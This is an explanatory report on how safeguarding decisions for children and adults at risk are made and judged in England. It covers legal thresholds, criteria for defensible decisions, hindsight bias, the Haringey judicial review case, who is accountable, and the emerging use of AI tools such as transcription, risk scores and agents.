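# Defensible and auditable safeguarding decisions, and the human who must answer for them when AI is used

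## Safeguarding decisions and where AI enters them

Safeguarding is the British term for protecting children, and adults who cannot fully protect themselves, from abuse and neglect. A safeguarding decision is a choice about whether and how to act on a concern that a child or an adult at risk is suffering harm, including the choice to do nothing. Teachers, nurses, police officers, social workers and judges make these decisions, usually with incomplete information and sometimes within hours.

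In England the central document for children is *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026*, which the Department for Education published in March 2026. It is statutory guidance, so local authorities (the councils that run children's social care), the police, health bodies and schools should comply with it unless exceptional circumstances arise. It defines safeguarding broadly, to include helping a family as soon as problems emerge and protecting children from maltreatment at home, elsewhere or online. Child protection is the part of safeguarding that concerns particular children whom practitioners suspect are suffering, or are likely to suffer, significant harm. Much of the law depends on the term "significant harm", which Parliament did not define with a number or medical test, so people have to judge whether it applies.

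### One concern, from noticing to court

Suppose a teaching assistant sees bruising on a seven-year-old's upper arm, and the boy and his mother explain it differently. The Department for Education's *Lead Child Protection Practitioner standards* (2026) list an injury that does not fit the explanation among the indicators of physical abuse. It is only an indicator, and the teaching assistant does not have to work out what happened. According to the department's summary for school staff, which was in draft in February 2026, staff should report any concern at once to the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) or the DSL's deputy. The DSL is the senior member of staff with lead responsibility for safeguarding.

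The next step is to refer the boy to the council's children's social care department. The DSL, or anyone else with a concern, can do this and should do it immediately if he may be suffering significant harm. A useful referral includes what the school knows about his development, his parents' capacity to look after him and any outside pressures on the family. According to the Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection* (2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes reporting child sexual abuse mandatory, but in June 2026 the government was still preparing to bring that duty into force.

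The council now has to make a threshold decision. A threshold is the level of concern at which a duty or power to act begins. Under *Working Together*, a practice supervisor or manager with a social work qualification should decide on the type of response within one working day of the referral. If a child's life is at risk or serious harm is imminent, the council, the police or the NSPCC (a children's charity with its own statutory powers) should act straight away, if possible with an emergency protection order from a court. Otherwise, the supervisor mainly decides whether to act under one of two sections of the Children Act 1989 or under neither.

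According to Medway Council's *About Section 17*, a child is "in need" under Section 17 if they are disabled or if, without the council's help, they are unlikely to reach or keep a reasonable standard of health and development, or are likely to suffer significant impairment of either. A child can qualify without any suspicion of abuse, and the council can help only if the family consents.

Under section 47, a council must make enquiries to decide whether to act if it has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm to a child in its area, whether that harm is already happening or only likely. It must also do so, even without that suspicion, when a child is under an emergency protection order or in police protection. If the supervisor thinks the bruise meets neither test, the council closes the referral. It should then tell the school what it decided and, where appropriate, why. A DSL who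 still disagrees should use the local escalation procedure.

If the supervisor does suspect significant harm, a strategy discussion follows with at least a social worker, a health practitioner and a police representative. They pool what each agency knows, and the council then decides whether to open a section 47 enquiry. A social worker leads the enquiry, seeing the boy alone, interviewing his parents, tracing the family's history and, in this case, probably asking a paediatrician to look at the arm. The assessment should reach a decision on next steps within 45 working days of the referral.

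The lead social worker decides what the enquiry has established. The concern may be unsubstantiated, or it may be substantiated but the boy is no longer at risk, perhaps because the man who gripped his arm has left the household. If he is still suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, the social worker should convene a child protection conference within 15 working days of the strategy discussion. Family members attend with the practitioners who know them, and the chair is someone who does not manage the case. If the conference agrees that he is at risk, it draws up an outline child protection plan, and a core group of family and practitioners meets within ten working days to fill in the detail. The first review takes place within three months, and later ones at intervals of no more than six months. The plan ends when practitioners judge that significant harm is no longer likely, or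 for other reasons, such as the child turning 18.

If a plan fails, or a case is too serious to wait for one, the council can apply to the family court for a care or supervision order under section 31. The judge may make an order only if satisfied that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, and that the cause is either care below what one could reasonably expect of a parent or that the child is beyond parental control. Even then, the court must not make an order unless it would be better for the child than making none. A care order gives the council parental responsibility and lets it decide how anyone else exercises theirs, but a supervision order does not, as The Transparency Project, which explains family law to the public, points out.

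Section 47 and section 31 both refer to "significant harm", but a council needs only reasonable cause to suspect it before making enquiries, whereas a judge must be satisfied before a child goes into care. Evidence that amply justifies an enquiry may therefore fall well short of justifying removal. The same documents can still be used at both stages. In its standards, the Department for Education reminds practitioners that criminal or civil courts may call for the records of strategy discussions and enquiries, and that the child may one day read them.

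Every area should have a multi-agency child protection team by March 2027, with specialist social workers, called lead child protection practitioners, running the child protection work.

Agencies abroad follow a similar sequence under other names. In the United States, a child protective services agency receives a "report", often through a telephone hotline, and "screens" it in or out; screening out is roughly equivalent to marking an English referral "no further action". A screened-in report leads to an investigation or a family assessment, and an investigation commonly ends in a finding of "substantiated" or "unsubstantiated". Australian agencies generally call the referral a "notification" or "report", then use "investigation" and "substantiation" for the later stages, and Australian courts make care and protection orders.

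### Adults at risk, and the people who work with them

Section 42 of the Care Act 2014 sets the main threshold for adults. A council must make enquiries, or have someone else make them, when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult in its area has needs for care and support, is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and because of those needs cannot protect themselves. Abuse includes financial abuse, such as theft, fraud or pressure over money. The test does not include the word "significant", so an older woman with dementia whose nephew takes small sums from her purse could meet it.

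The process that follows is less prescribed than for children. An enquiry may be anything from a conversation with the adult to a formal multi-agency plan, according to Plymouth City Council's *The Local Authority's responsibilities under the Care Act 2014*. Waltham Forest Council's *What is a section 42 enquiry?* explains that an enquiry usually starts with the adult's wishes, which often determine the next step. The council's powers are also weaker than for children. Section 42 contains no express power to enter a home, and the Care Act abolished, in England, an old power to remove people in need of care from their homes.

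Other safeguarding decisions concern people who may have caused harm. If a member of staff had caused the boy's bruise, the case might have reached the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), the government body that keeps separate lists of people barred from working with children and with vulnerable adults. Barred people may not do "regulated activity", which includes teaching and giving adults personal care, such as washing someone who cannot manage alone. The DBS can bar people who have not been convicted of a crime. Its decisions can end a career, and they protect people the barred worker has never met.

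### Missed harm and unwarranted intervention

People making safeguarding decisions can miss harm, leaving a child or adult with whoever is causing it, or they can intervene when the facts do not warrant it. Unwarranted intervention also harms people. The Department for Education's standards describe even the decision to hold a strategy discussion as a high-impact intervention, though it comes long before anyone proposes to remove a child.

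Moving the threshold for investigation reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 referrals involve a child suffering serious harm. A team that investigates 100 referrals might find 30 of those children, miss 20, and investigate 70 families where no child was suffering serious harm. If it investigates 300, it might find 45 and miss only five, but it would also investigate 255 such families. Only better information, or better reasoning about the same information, can reduce both errors at once. The 255 enquiries would not all be mistakes, since the legal test is reasonable suspicion, and a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be false.

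Human failings can cause both unwarranted and missed interventions. *Working Together* warns practitioners that wanting to think the best of adults leads them to miss harm. The standards warn against prejudice about a family's background and against discomfort in tackling issues that involve people from minority backgrounds. Such prejudice can lead to an unwarranted intervention, and such discomfort can lead to a missed one.

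The safeguarding system is much better at detecting failures to protect adults than unwarranted interventions in their lives. Under section 44 of the Care Act, a local safeguarding board must arrange a review when an adult has died from, or survived, serious abuse or neglect and there is reasonable cause for concern about how agencies worked together. The board may review other cases, but it has no equivalent duty when agencies intervene without cause.

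Doing nothing is also a safeguarding decision, with consequences like any other. In the example, the teaching assistant could have kept quiet, the DSL could have decided to wait and see, and the supervisor could have marked the referral "no further action". The boy's situation at home would have been the same in all three cases. The assistant's silence would have left no record. The DSL's decision should have left one, because the Department for Education's summary for school staff instructs them to record the decisions made on every concern and the reasons for them. The supervisor's decision should have left one too, as the council should report it to the school. *Working Together* says agencies at a strategy discussion should record every decision, "including a decision not to take further action and the reason for it".

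Closure ends attention to a concern, so a mistaken closure is also less likely to be caught than a mistaken escalation. If the DSL escalates a harmless bruise, a supervisor looks at it the next day and can correct the mistake, but if the DSL closes a serious one, nobody might look again until there is another injury. Other practitioners can challenge a closure, but only if they know about it and still have doubts.

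### Five uses of AI

AI can itself be a source of harm, for instance when someone uses it to groom a child. As a tool for the people making safeguarding decisions, it now comes in five forms:

- An AI transcription tool records a visit or meeting, turns it into text and usually drafts the case note or form, with the help of a language model (an AI system that produces text by predicting what should follow the text it is given).
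- A language model can also summarise a long file, such as ten years of a family's contact with services or the papers in a barring case, for someone who has no time to read it all.
- A statistical model can turn recorded facts about a person or family into a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a stated outcome is, such as a child's entering care within two years.
- Monitoring software can raise an alert, an automated message telling staff that something may need a safeguarding response, from data such as pupils' online activity or movement sensors in an older person's home.
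- An agent is software that takes steps by itself, so that it might receive a referral, search several databases for the family, fill in the form and send it on with nobody acting in between.

These uses affect different stages of a safeguarding case. Alerts come at the start, before any person has noticed anything. Risk scores matter most at the threshold decision, while drafted notes and summaries inform the enquiry and everything after it, including the court case. The first four uses change what a decision-maker sees or when they see it, but an agent with permission to close a referral would itself make the safeguarding decision.

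These tools are in use, but how common they are in 2026 is harder to establish. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, reports that councils have formally adopted some AI tools and that staff also use tools informally, which it calls "shadow" use. The briefing draws on six discussions with suppliers and sector bodies and one session in August 2026 with 54 participants from a range of councils and roles. This evidence shows that councils differ a great deal, with some in established technical partnerships and others deliberately waiting, but it cannot show what share of councils use any particular tool. Participants had not settled whether such tools belong in safeguarding work at all, and some thought a ban would only lead staff to hide their use.

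Councils were already experimenting with AI in children's social care by 2025, and generative AI, which produces new text or images, was the most common type in case recording, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report by Research in Practice for the Department for Education. The appeal is clear from a survey it cites of 350 social workers by their professional association. They worked an average of 45 hours a week, of which 29 went on computer work or paperwork and 11 on time face to face with children and families. The report also lists automated tasks and workflows, a step towards agents, among the types of AI in use for case recording. In schools and colleges, the statutory guidance, *Keeping children safe in education*, has covered online filtering and monitoring systems since at least 2023.

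## What makes a decision defensible

A defensible decision is one that was lawful and well reasoned on the information available at the time, whatever happened afterwards. Safeguarding took much of its thinking on this from probation, where officers decide how closely to supervise people who have committed crimes. According to HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), the manual for prison and probation staff in England and Wales, less than 0.5% of the caseload commit a further offence serious enough to qualify for a formal review. An officer who rated everyone as safe would be right more than 99 times in 100. The service therefore needs a way to judge the decision itself, because counting how often officers turn out to be right cannot distinguish good officers from careless ones.

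### The criteria

Hazel Kemshall, a criminologist at De Montfort University, and her colleagues set out such a standard in a training resource for probation staff in 2011. It has six criteria, which carry over easily to the boy with the bruised arm:

- The decision-maker took all reasonable steps. A supervisor who closes the referral without ringing the school probably has not.
- They used reliable methods of assessment, such as a recognised framework, and did not go on instinct alone.
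- They collected information and evaluated it thoroughly. In the boy's case that means getting both explanations of the bruise and forming a view on which is more credible.
- They recorded the decision and then carried it out.
- They followed policies and procedures, including the limit of one working day for deciding how to respond.
- They and their managers took an investigative approach, going to look for what they did not know.

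Safeguarding boards, the local bodies that coordinate the agencies, now publish definitions that differ from this list mainly in emphasis. OSAB, the safeguarding adults board in Oldham, repeats most of it and adds that the practitioner should have weighed different options. Adult Protection South Lanarkshire has a seven-part definition that includes professional curiosity, which means exploring what is happening in a family rather than accepting a single account at face value. Both boards expect the practitioner to have used all the information "available/discoverable" at the time. Because this includes discoverable information, a social worker cannot defend closing a case by saying she did not know about an earlier injury if one call to the GP would have told her.

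Practitioners can fall short of this without noticing. *Adult Safeguarding Observed* (Dixon, 2023) describes a social worker who received a report that home carers had been rough with an older man and cut his skin. She rang the care agency and the man's wife, but not the man. When Dixon asked why, the social worker said the wife's account had been so clear. The wife may well have been right, but the social worker had left out the person who was there and whom the enquiry was meant to protect.

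Crawford's (2023) *YJS Risk Management Guidance (including Safety and Well-being)*, for youth justice staff in Enfield, quotes a shorter test from the Youth Justice Board. It requires staff to collect information thoroughly, consider all of it alongside well-established research, link the evidence clearly to the conclusion, and follow the correct procedure. The test leaves out recording, but it is the most direct of the lists about reasoning. A practitioner can gather all the information and still reason badly. Kemshall (2021), in *Bias and error in risk assessment and management*, gives the example of a man who loses his job and then does harm. An officer who concludes that a new job will make him safe may have mistaken sequence for cause, since any stressful event might set him off. Kemshall also describes confirmatory bias, which is selecting and weighing information so that it supports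 a first impression. She recommends writing down the first impression and the evidence for it, then deliberately arguing the opposite. HMPPS similarly tells probation staff to explain why they gave the opposing evidence less weight.

All these lists set professional standards for careful work, but they do not specify how much concern justifies acting. They also do not protect anyone from a bad procedure. Kemshall notes that some academics describe whole organisations as dangerous because their policies are unsound and their supervision is poor. A practitioner in such an organisation could follow every rule and still leave a child in danger.

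### Defensible, correct and defensive

A decision is correct if events bear it out. A supervisor who closes a referral without reading it may be correct, if the child happens to be safe, but could not defend the decision. When a supervisor investigates thoroughly, finds nothing and closes the case, the decision may be defensible even if the child is later hurt.

Defensive practice means making or recording decisions to avoid blame instead of to protect the person at risk. It can look like careful work, since both produce long files and frequent consultations with managers. OSAB warns that defensive risk assessment can deny people freedom, control and autonomy. Crawford points out that staff who overrate risk also strain the service by drawing too many children into panels and extra audits. *In defence of actuarialism*, a study of risk decisions in social work, found that practitioners' own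 judgement pushed risk levels above what statistical calculation warranted, and attributed their risk aversion to fear of blame.

One popular definition may add to that fear. OSAB quotes Kemshall's 2009 description of defensible decisions as ones that will "withstand the harsh scrutiny of hindsight bias". Kemshall adds that they should be informed, balanced, proportionate and just, so she is not recommending self-protection. But a practitioner who reads only the first half will ask what an unfair critic might say after a death, and intervening is nearly always the safest answer to that critic. It is better to define a defensible decision by how well someone made it, and to treat withstanding criticism as a likely result.

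### How likely is likely enough

Some simple decision theory shows why a good decision can end badly. Let p be the probability that a child will suffer serious harm if nobody intervenes. Let M be the loss from missing that harm, and W the loss from intervening in a family where no harm would have occurred. Assume for now that intervention always prevents the harm. Leaving the family alone then has an expected loss of pM, and intervening has an expected loss of (1 − p)W. Intervening is better when

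pM > (1 − p)W, or, rearranged, p > W/(M + W).

If missing harm is nine times as bad as intervening wrongly (M = 9, W = 1), the threshold is 1/10, so the supervisor should intervene when the probability of harm is above 10%.

If 100 families each have an 8% probability of serious harm to a child, leaving them all alone gives an expected total loss of 8 × 9 = 72 units, and intervening in all of them gives 92 × 1 = 92. The supervisor should therefore leave them alone, although about eight of the children will suffer serious harm. If the probability were 12%, leaving the families alone would give a loss of 108 and intervening 88, so the supervisor should intervene, although about 88 families would not need it. All 200 decisions would be right, but an inquiry into any of the eight children would still find that the supervisor had closed the case before the child was hurt, and any of the 88 families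 could truthfully complain that they had done nothing wrong.

Outcomes are still evidence, though a single one is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the risk for the 100 families in the first group was really 20%, not the 8% the supervisor estimated. Learning that the child in one particular family came to harm multiplies the odds in favour of 20% over 8% by two and a half, which is not enough to show that the supervisor judged badly. If 20 of the 100 children came to harm, when the estimate implied about eight, that would be hard to explain as bad luck. A council can therefore use outcomes to check a team's judgement over many cases, but cannot use the outcome of one case to show that the decision was wrong.

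The rule is less useful for running a child protection team, partly because it needs M and W on a single scale, and they are different kinds of loss that fall on different people. M is a child's injury or death, while W might be a mother's career, or a child's trust in her parents after a stranger has questioned her alone. No fact establishes that the ratio is nine to one. If it were 19 to one, the threshold would drop to 5%, and the supervisor should then intervene with the families at 8%. Kemshall similarly writes that choices about risk always involve values, and that practitioners should be explicit about which are personal and which their professional peers would accept as reasonable.

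The assumption that intervention works is also optimistic. If it prevents harm only half the time, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%, because the burden on wrongly investigated families stays the same while the benefit halves. A supervisor also usually has more than two options. A phone call to a school burdens a family far less than an enquiry, and an enquiry far less than removal, so each step has its own threshold. English law similarly sets a lower threshold for an enquiry than for a care order.

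But nobody can safely turn those legal thresholds into numbers. In Re H (1996), the House of Lords held that, for a care order, harm is "likely" when there is a real possibility of it that a court cannot sensibly ignore, given its nature and gravity. As with the decision rule, graver harm justifies acting on a lower probability. The Lords also held, however, that the judge must base the prediction on facts proved on the balance of probabilities, not on suspicions. A family given a 30% probability of harm by a statistical model could therefore fall short of the test if nobody can prove anything about what has happened at home.

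Families also have rights that do not depend on any calculation. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, and a public body must justify any interference as lawful, necessary and proportionate. Adults with the mental capacity to decide for themselves may generally choose to live with a risk that a social worker would rather remove. The social workers Dixon interviewed often used risk assessments to defend that choice against colleagues who wanted to stop people with learning disabilities from taking any risks.

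Finally, hardly anyone making these decisions knows p. Some of Dixon's social workers filled in a grid that scored likelihood and severity from one to five each, but the scores recorded professional opinion, and none of the social workers mentioned using statistics. The rule is still useful because it separates two disagreements that people in a meeting easily confuse, one about how likely the harm is and the other about how bad it would be to act wrongly compared with failing to act.

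### Judging after the event

People who know how a story ended overestimate how predictable the ending was. Psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) demonstrated this. In one experiment, participants read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who weren't told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Groups told that one of the other outcomes had occurred also gave that outcome a higher probability. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their estimates.

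A reviewer reading a file after a child's death knows the outcome, like the participants who knew the result. If the true risk was 8% and the threshold 10%, the reviewer only has to overestimate the risk slightly to conclude that the supervisor should have acted. An entry that looked ordinary among dozens of others, such as a missed appointment, now looks like a warning. Hindsight probably biases professional reviewers in the same direction, but the size of the effect may differ because Fischhoff's participants judged a distant war from a paragraph, while reviewers have the full records.

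Even a reviewer who gets the probability right may judge the decision unfairly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this with students in a series of experiments, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor went ahead. Participants rated the decision on a scale from clearly correct to incorrect and inexcusable. They rated it lower when the man died than when he survived, even though they were told the risk in both cases and the doctor had known the same things.

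This is outcome bias, which distorts the reviewer's verdict even when p is fixed, whereas hindsight bias distorts the reviewer's estimate of p. In real cases some attention to the outcome is reasonable, because a bad result can prompt a reviewer to look for something the decision-maker overlooked. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by giving their participants all the relevant information.

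Asking reviewers to be fair will do little to reduce either bias. One safeguard would be to give reviewers the file only up to the moment of decision, mixed in with files from cases that ended well, and have them commit to a judgement before they learn what happened. Organisations that want to learn from cases often ask staff to use hindsight. South Australia's Department for Child Protection's *Decision making Practice Paper* (2025), for example, invites staff to consider whether they would make the same decision again, knowing what they know now. That is a sensible prompt for reflection, but a practitioner who answers "no" is not admitting that the original decision was indefensible.

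### How far practitioners agree

Competent practitioners do not always reach the same conclusion from the same facts, so a reviewer cannot test a decision just by asking a few of them what they would have done. *Decision making in child protection* (Rami Benbenishty and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 828 practitioners in Israel, the Netherlands, Northern Ireland and Spain read about the same case of alleged maltreatment. They judged whether the maltreatment was substantiated, how great the risk was and what should happen next. Their answers differed significantly between countries on most measures, and also varied with their general attitudes, for example towards removing children from home. The researchers varied whether the mother wanted her child removed, but this made no difference to the answers.

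Written cases leave out a great deal, including discussion with colleagues. *Sensemaking strategies of social workers* (Gregory and Morrow, 2026) drew on more than 350 hours of observation and 32 interviews in children's teams in England and an adult team in Scotland. Gregory and Morrow found social workers sorting cases quickly into familiar types, such as "neglect" or "chaotic lifestyle", sometimes from the referral alone. "You can spot it a mile off," one of them said. Conversations in the office then gave people a chance to slow down, test the label and hear a colleague object. The study shows how disagreement might arise and how teams might correct it, but it did not measure how often two workers would reach the same decision.

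Structured tools are the usual remedy, and HMPPS values them because they make staff consider the same factors, though it concedes that assessors may still rate the same person differently. Under the decision rule, one reason may be that they weigh mistakes differently. Two social workers could agree that a child's risk is 8% but disagree about whether to act, because one thinks missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful enquiry and the other thinks it is 19 times as bad. More information about the child would not resolve their disagreement about how bad each mistake is.

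Reasonable practitioners differ, so a decision can be defensible without being the only one a good practitioner would have made. Some latitude is unavoidable, but it means that what happens to a family may depend on who was on duty when the referral arrived. This makes the reasons for a decision more important, because without them neither the family nor another professional can tell whether it came from considered judgement or personal inclination.

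### What a court asks

A person affected by a public body's decision can ask the High Court for judicial review. The court does not decide the case again. In a judgment about the Parole Board, published by The National Archives, the judges described their task as ruling on the legality of an expert body's decision, not on the merits of its evaluation. A court reviewing a safeguarding decision therefore will not ask whether it would have opened an enquiry into this family. It will ask questions like these:

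- Did the council have the legal power to do what it did, and did it apply the right test?
- Did it take reasonable steps to find the relevant facts, and did it keep irrelevant ones out of the decision?
- Was the decision rational, or was it one that no reasonable council could have reached on those facts?
- Was the procedure fair to the people it affected?
- Where the law required reasons, did the council give adequate ones?

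The South Australian department's steps for a fair decision are involving the people concerned, telling them what it proposes to do, and considering what they say before making the decision final. In an emergency, staff may not be able to take all these steps and keep the child safe. The department also asks staff to choose "the best option in the circumstances", which is more than a court would require on judicial review. A council can lawfully choose the second-best option if its reasons are sound.

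The case of R (AB and CD) v Haringey, which the High Court decided in March 2013, illustrates these questions. The family law blog post *Haranguing Haringey*, by suesspiciousminds, quotes much of the judgment. In April 2011 Haringey Council, in London, received an unsigned letter from someone who claimed to be a neighbour. It described a mother screaming at a girl of about seven, pulling her along by the arm and slapping her. The council's social workers contacted the girl's GP and school before they contacted her parents, who were both qualified social workers. The council's social workers told the GP that the council was already working with the family, which was untrue.

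When the council did ring, the mother objected that it had ignored its own procedures, and on 4 May she emailed the head of service. The next day the head of service wrote to tell the parents that the council had begun a section 47 enquiry. A social worker visited, interviewed the parents and spoke to the girl separately. By 10 May the social worker had concluded that the girl was not at risk of significant harm and that the letter was very probably malicious.

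The parents asked for judicial review, and the council's defence failed because it had no proper record of a section 47 decision. Local Government Lawyer's *Council ordered to pay damages to parents in s. 47 enquiry dispute* reports that the head of service had not entered the decision in the case notes or involved the team manager responsible. Apart from her letter, the only evidence of it was a passing remark in an assessment document from late June. The judge, Anthony Thornton, found it "inconceivable" that anyone would take so serious a step so casually, and held that the council had never made a section 47 decision.

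Thornton added that the decision would have been unlawful if the council had made it. Reasonable suspicion had to arise in the initial assessment, which was then the first and less intrusive stage of the process, and only exceptional circumstances could justify cutting that stage short. The council had an untested, anonymous letter and had not yet seen the girl. Thornton thought the head of service had reacted hastily to the mother's email, which was a complaint about procedure and not evidence that a child was being hurt. He held that a decision made in that way would have ignored most of the crucial matters and been "wholly unreasonable and unsustainable". He also found that the council had acted unlawfully in approaching the GP and school without the parents' consent. He quashed the supposed decision, and the council had to pay the parents £2,000, which a news report archived by News Sniffer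 describes as compensation for infringing their Article 8 rights.

The council's final conclusion about the girl was, as far as anyone knows, correct, and no child came to harm through its mistakes. The court still found against the council, so the outcome cannot have been the test. The ruling left councils free to look into anonymous letters, because the parents had dropped their challenge to the initial assessment. The council was at fault for jumping to a more serious step, a section 47 enquiry, without grounds. Thornton explained that this step is grave because it can end the career of anyone who works with children, and a wrongly suspected parent has few ways to clear their name.

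Some agencies drew too broad a lesson from the Haringey judgment. The Home Office's *Multi Agency Working and Information Sharing Project Final report* (2014) records that safeguarding experts had heard colleagues treat it as a ban on sharing information without parents' consent. The report rejected that reading. Data protection law at the time allowed agencies to share sensitive information with consent, or without it if sharing was necessary and proportionate for a statutory function such as child protection. A practitioner who withheld information about a child in danger because of the judgment would have acted defensively and misunderstood the case.

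Judicial review also depends on someone noticing that something went wrong. AB and CD knew child protection procedure well enough to see at once that the council had not followed it, and the blog post mentions a debate over whether their profession got them a better outcome. A parent without that knowledge might have accepted what the letter of 5 May said.

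## The people the law holds responsible

In the Haringey case, the head of service wrote the letter, a social worker visited the family, and the council paid the £2,000. Doing a task, being accountable for it and being legally liable for it are separate, and they often don't all fall to the same person or body.

The person who rings the GP or types the note is carrying out a task. The accountable person has authority over the decision, must explain it and can face consequences for it. Liability means that a court can order someone to pay, undo what they did or convict them. Suppose a school dismisses a teaching assistant for hurting a child. Under the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), the DSL should refer the assistant to the Disclosure and Barring Service. An administrator might fill in the form, but the DSL would have to explain to the head and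 governors if it was never sent. The legal duty to refer, however, falls on the employer, which commits a criminal offence if it fails to refer when the criteria are met.

Legal liability is usually narrower than accountability. In CN v Poole Borough Council (2019), two brothers sued a council for leaving them in a home where neighbours harassed them for years. The Supreme Court held that the council owed them no duty of care in negligence, because it had not taken on responsibility for their safety. In HXA v Surrey County Council (2023), the court held that investigating a child's situation does not by itself create such a duty. A child whom a council failed to protect may have a claim under the Human Rights Act 1998, but only for the most serious failures. A council may therefore have to explain a missed case to inspectors, a review and the newspapers without owing the child damages.

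### Duties on councils, decisions by officers

Section 47 of the Children Act 1989 places the duty to make enquiries on the local authority, not on a named social worker or manager. The authority is a corporation and can act only through people. Local government legislation lets a council delegate its functions to committees, leading councillors and officers (its employees), and councils publish schemes showing which officers may make which decisions. An officer several levels below the director therefore usually makes the decision, but in law it is the council's.

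Under *Working Together*, the police and health staff at the strategy discussion about the boy with the bruised arm should be senior enough to commit their own agencies, but the council still decides whether to open an enquiry. The lead social worker decides what follows the enquiry, but a supervisor or manager should review the judgement about how much harm the boy faces. If the council decides against a child protection conference, the school or the GP can ask it to hold one.

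A range of people, including some who are not social workers, can be the lead practitioner for a family receiving help. If a section 47 enquiry begins and the lead practitioner is not a social worker, a qualified supervisor or team manager should lead the investigation. Once a child has a protection plan, the lead practitioner should always be a social worker. Councils should set out in local protocols which decisions belong to the lead practitioner and which to the supervisor, so a family who wants to know who made a decision may need to see the protocol as well as the file.

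Under section 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, each multi-agency child protection team will have to include at least one social worker, one health professional, one police representative and one person with experience in education. In November 2026 the section was in force only for limited purposes, and the Department for Education expected the detailed regulations to follow in 2027. The department's *Families first partnership programme guide year 2* describes the teams as leading child protection decision-making, but the Act gives them the narrower purpose of supporting the council in its section 47 duties. If a team agreed not to open an enquiry and a child then came to harm, the council could not defend itself by saying that the police member had agreed.

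Within these teams, the lead child protection practitioner will oversee decisions about protection plans. The Department for Education's standards for the role are not yet statutory, but the department is considering making them so and marking the role on the social work register. Above the teams, the "lead safeguarding partners" are the heads of the council, the local NHS board and the police force. Government guidance calls them "ultimately accountable" for safeguarding children locally. That makes them answerable for how well the agencies work together, but it would be odd to ask them to explain an individual decision, such as a supervisor's decision to close a referral about one bruise.

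For adults, the law is stricter about who can exercise the council's functions. The Care Act 2014 lets a council authorise outside organisations to carry out most of its care functions, but not safeguarding. A council can ask a care provider or an NHS trust to make enquiries about a woman whose nephew takes money from her purse, but the council remains responsible for deciding whether action is needed.

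### The designated safeguarding lead

In a state school, the main legal duty to safeguard pupils falls on the governing body or academy trust. It must have regard to the 2026 edition of *Keeping children safe in education*, in force since 1 September. The guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice to follow unless there is good reason not to. It uses "should" for almost everything about the designated safeguarding lead (DSL).

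The DSL should be a member of the school's leadership team with the status and authority to do the job, and the job description should state the lead responsibility explicitly. The owner of an independent school should not be its DSL. If a school has a single owner instead of a governing body, the Department for Education wants steps taken to ensure that the DSL can act independently, particularly if someone makes an allegation against the owner or the owner's family. For example, the appointment could state that the DSL's duties include contacting the council's designated officer for allegations against staff.

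A school may appoint deputies, who are trained to the same standard as the DSL. The DSL can delegate activities to them, such as taking a teacher's call, making a referral or attending a strategy discussion, but should not delegate the lead responsibility. If a deputy mishandles the report about the boy, the deputy must explain their decisions, and the DSL must explain how the school trained and supervised the deputy.

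The 2026 edition also has new rules on cover. The DSL or a deputy should always be available during school hours in term time, normally in person, and schools should now have robust arrangements for when the DSL is ill, on leave or otherwise away. The guidance gives a confidential shared mailbox as an example. In *KCSiE 2026*, a note for the law firm Browne Jacobson, Durbridge (2026) suggests that most DSLs already do something like this. He finds no obligation to provide cover in the school holidays, except for out-of-term activities, but observes that many DSLs check their messages anyway.

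Concerns can arrive in a mailbox at any hour. Under the guidance, cover arrangements should ensure that someone monitors them and acts on them without delay. A school that added software to sort the messages would still need a trained person on duty who knew they were responsible for monitoring and acting on concerns.

The guidance is much less exact about whether the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) has enough time. The Department for Education's July 2026 response to the consultation on *Keeping children safe in education 2026* reports that 94% of the DSLs and deputies who answered felt confident in the role, and 56% had held it for more than five years. Respondents also described growing demands and emotional strain, and some wanted the post to be full-time. The government declined to set a minimum capacity and left staffing to each school. People who answer a consultation may not be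 typical, and confidence doesn't show whether a DSL can read every concern properly. A school can follow the rules on title and training and still give the DSL too little time to make a defensible decision.

The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) takes lead responsibility for online safety, including understanding the filtering and monitoring systems. A member of the senior leadership team is responsible for reviewing whether those systems work, with support from the DSL and IT staff, at least once every academic year. The review should check that filtering works on every internet-connected device in all relevant locations, and the school should keep a record of the checks. The DSL has to explain why nobody responded if monitoring software flags a pupil's search about suicide and no one acts, while the senior leader has to answer for a laptop the software never covered. In a small school,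 one person may hold both posts.

### The social worker's own duties

Social workers also have duties beyond those set by their employer. To stay on the register, every social worker in England must meet the professional standards of the regulator, Social Work England. Its 2019 standards require social workers to be accountable for the quality of their practice and their decisions, and to record how they reached those decisions. Social workers must also make clear who is accountable for delegated work, and fulfil that responsibility when it is theirs.

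If a manager tells a social worker to close a case, the council may ask whether she followed the instruction, and the regulator may separately ask whether a competent social worker would have followed it without objecting. The regulator can restrict her practice, suspend her or remove her from the register even if nobody sues the council. A designated safeguarding lead has no equivalent registration for safeguarding work, although one who is a teacher is subject to the separate rules on teacher misconduct.

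### Victoria Climbié and the director's post

Victoria Climbié was eight when she died in London in February 2000, after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. A pathologist counted 128 injuries. Four councils' social services departments, two police child protection teams, two hospitals and an NSPCC centre had had contact with her. In his public inquiry report, published in January 2003, Lord Laming, a former chief inspector of social services, identified at least 12 occasions when services could have intervened, mostly by doing fairly simple things.

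Laming found that the front-line work was generally very poor, but he directed his strongest criticism at managers and senior members of the organisations. Some managers had told him that their role was strategic and that they had not known what was happening in their own offices, but he thought finding out was part of their job. He addressed many of his 108 recommendations to the holders of specific posts, so that someone would have to carry them out. One required directors of social services to ensure that supervisors regularly read, reviewed and signed case files.

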